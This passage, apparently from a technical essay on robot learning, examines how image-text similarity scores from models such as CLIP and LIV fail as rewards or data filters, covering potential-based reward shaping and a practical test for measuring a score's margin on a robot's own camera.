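Adding raw LIV similarity to the success signal made the robot perform worse, and adding CLIP made almost no difference on average. More than half of FuRL's gain over raw LIV came with the second controller, so better exploration mattered as much as a better score. No version learned to insert a peg or to pick up an object and place it. FuRL also needs a signal that marks when the robot has succeeded, which someone with only a goal sentence doesn't have.

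False rewards damage learning more than missed rewards do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random and found that learning collapsed as false rewards increased but tolerated missed rewards much better. One reason is that most states a robot visits are failures. If one state in 100 meets the goal and the score wrongly rewards 5% of the others, about five rewards in six are false. Missing 5% of the successes would remove only one true reward in 20.

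Huang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in three games. Agents given similarity rewards from fine-tuned encoders scored 41% and 49% below agents rewarded only for finding new situations. Agents with neither reward scored 28% below, so the similarity rewards were worse than no extra reward. In one game, the agent received similarity rewards for falling off cliffs. Giving the reward only once, and only above a high threshold, raised one model's MiniGrid score from 12.4 to 31.2, still well below the 55.5 for novelty rewards alone.

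Using the score as a reward at every step can also make stalling more rewarding than finishing the task. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that hovers near the target instead of placing the object. Suppose every frame scores about 0.25, and finishing adds a reward of 1 but ends the attempt. Finishing at step 40 then gives a total reward of about 11, while hovering for 100 steps gives about 25.

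For the block and bowl, a robot trained this way may build whichever arrangement scores higher, regardless of the instruction. With the drawer, it may find that an arm pose earns more reward than opening the drawer the last few centimetres. A robot learning to grasp can close its fingers in front of the block and get nearly the full reward.

### Filtering recorded attempts

A score can also select which recordings a robot should imitate. This is safer than using the score as a reward, because the recordings already exist and the robot can't search for new ways to raise the score. But the filter's quality depends heavily on how many attempts succeeded. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeded, the rest were near misses, and the filter keeps recordings that score above the midpoint between the average success and the average near miss. With a margin of 0.03, 61% of the kept recordings are successes,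 but with a margin of 0.002 only 12% are, barely more than the 10% before filtering.

A stricter threshold helps only if the margin is large enough. *VLAW* (2026) filters robot attempts with a generative judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, whose plain yes-or-no answers let too many failures through. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts. But with a cosine margin of 0.002, a threshold two standard deviations above the near-miss average would reject 96% of the successes. Even if half of the attempts had succeeded, only 61% of those kept would be successes.

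The errors can also be systematic. If the filter keeps recordings of both arrangements for "block left of bowl", the robot learns that either one satisfies the instruction. It learns to stop early from recordings that end with a drawer half open, and to lift an empty gripper from recordings of missed grasps. These habits can become more common when the robot records new attempts for another round of filtering.

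### Adding a weak score to a reliable success signal

The reply to all this is that a poor score can still speed up learning if something else decides whether the robot has succeeded. The score then serves only as a hint about where to explore. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such hints leave the best policy unchanged if they take a particular form. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must be

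$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$$

where $\Psi$, the potential, is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the robot discounts later rewards. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Psi(s_T)-\Psi(s_0)$$

If attempts have a finite length, $\Psi$ must be zero in every state where an attempt ends. The hints then add up to $-\Psi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does, so they can't change how policies rank. If $\Psi(s_T)$ is the raw goal score instead, the hints reward the robot for ending in a high-scoring near miss.

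No other form of added reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the task. Simply adding the cosine at each step doesn't have it, and neither does Reward-Zero's bonus for being nearly finished.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested the idea with labels from small generative models. A model compared pairs of images, and a network trained on its choices supplied the potential. The labels were right 47.7% of the time for opening a drawer and 48.5% for opening a door, no better than always choosing the same image. The robot still did slightly better on these tasks than with the success signal alone. On some of the other tasks, learning got worse when a reward trained on the same kind of labels was added directly, without the potential formula.

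On the door task, they also replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of the labels were right. When every label was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first but eventually mastered the task. In the illustrative case, a margin of about 0.0036 would give 60% accuracy. But the artificial errors were random, while CLIP's may all be in the same direction, as they seem to have been on Chen and colleagues' drawer pairs.

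The guarantee covers the best possible policy, not how long the robot takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that these hints have the same effect on certain learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of how good each state is, so a misleading potential acts like a bad first guess that the robot must correct through experience. Xu and colleagues also point out that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last step earns almost the same total reward as one that never grasped it. They add rewards for milestones so that partial progress still counts.

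A good potential can help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee success. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used progress estimates from a model that takes several camera views as input and was adapted to the task from one demonstration. The robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), an image-based potential helped a simulated robot learn several tasks that it did not learn from the success signal alone, but the robot never learned assembly.

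The success signal can come from sensors. A contact switch can detect when a drawer is fully open or closed, and force sensors in the fingers can detect a block. If the signal comes from a success judge instead, shaping preserves the judge's errors.

### A test on the robot's own camera

Anyone planning to use a goal score can measure its margin in an afternoon. They need the actual camera, encoder and goal sentence or picture, and about 50 matched pairs of images. Each pair shows a success and a near miss with the same lighting, objects and arm pose. The near misses should show the errors that matter, such as the block and bowl swapped, the drawer a few centimetres short of fully open, or the fingers closed beside the block.

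1. **Score each pair.** Subtract the near miss's score from the success's and record the average margin and the share of positive margins. With 50 pairs, an uninformative score will usually get between 36% and 64% right.
2. **Reverse the goal.** For spatial relations, score the same images with the opposite sentence. If the higher-scoring image stays the same in most pairs, the score favours one arrangement regardless of the instruction.
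3. **Measure the irrelevant variation.** Leave the objects alone, then move the arm and change the lighting. The standard deviation of these scores is the $\sigma$ to compare with the margin.
4. **Mix the pairs.** Compare every success with every near miss, which gives 2,500 comparisons from 50 pairs. If the score does well on matched pairs but poorly here, it registers the goal but irrelevant details overwhelm it. A steadier camera or a fixed arm pose may then be enough.
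5. **Test the intended use.** To choose a goal frame, check the top-scoring images from a large collection. For stopping, run the score over whole failed attempts and record how often it ever passes the threshold. For filtering, use the same proportion of failures as in the real recordings.

If the score will be used as the reward for learning, the test should be repeated during training on the robot's highest-scoring attempts, because by then the robot may have found a pose that was in none of the original pairs.
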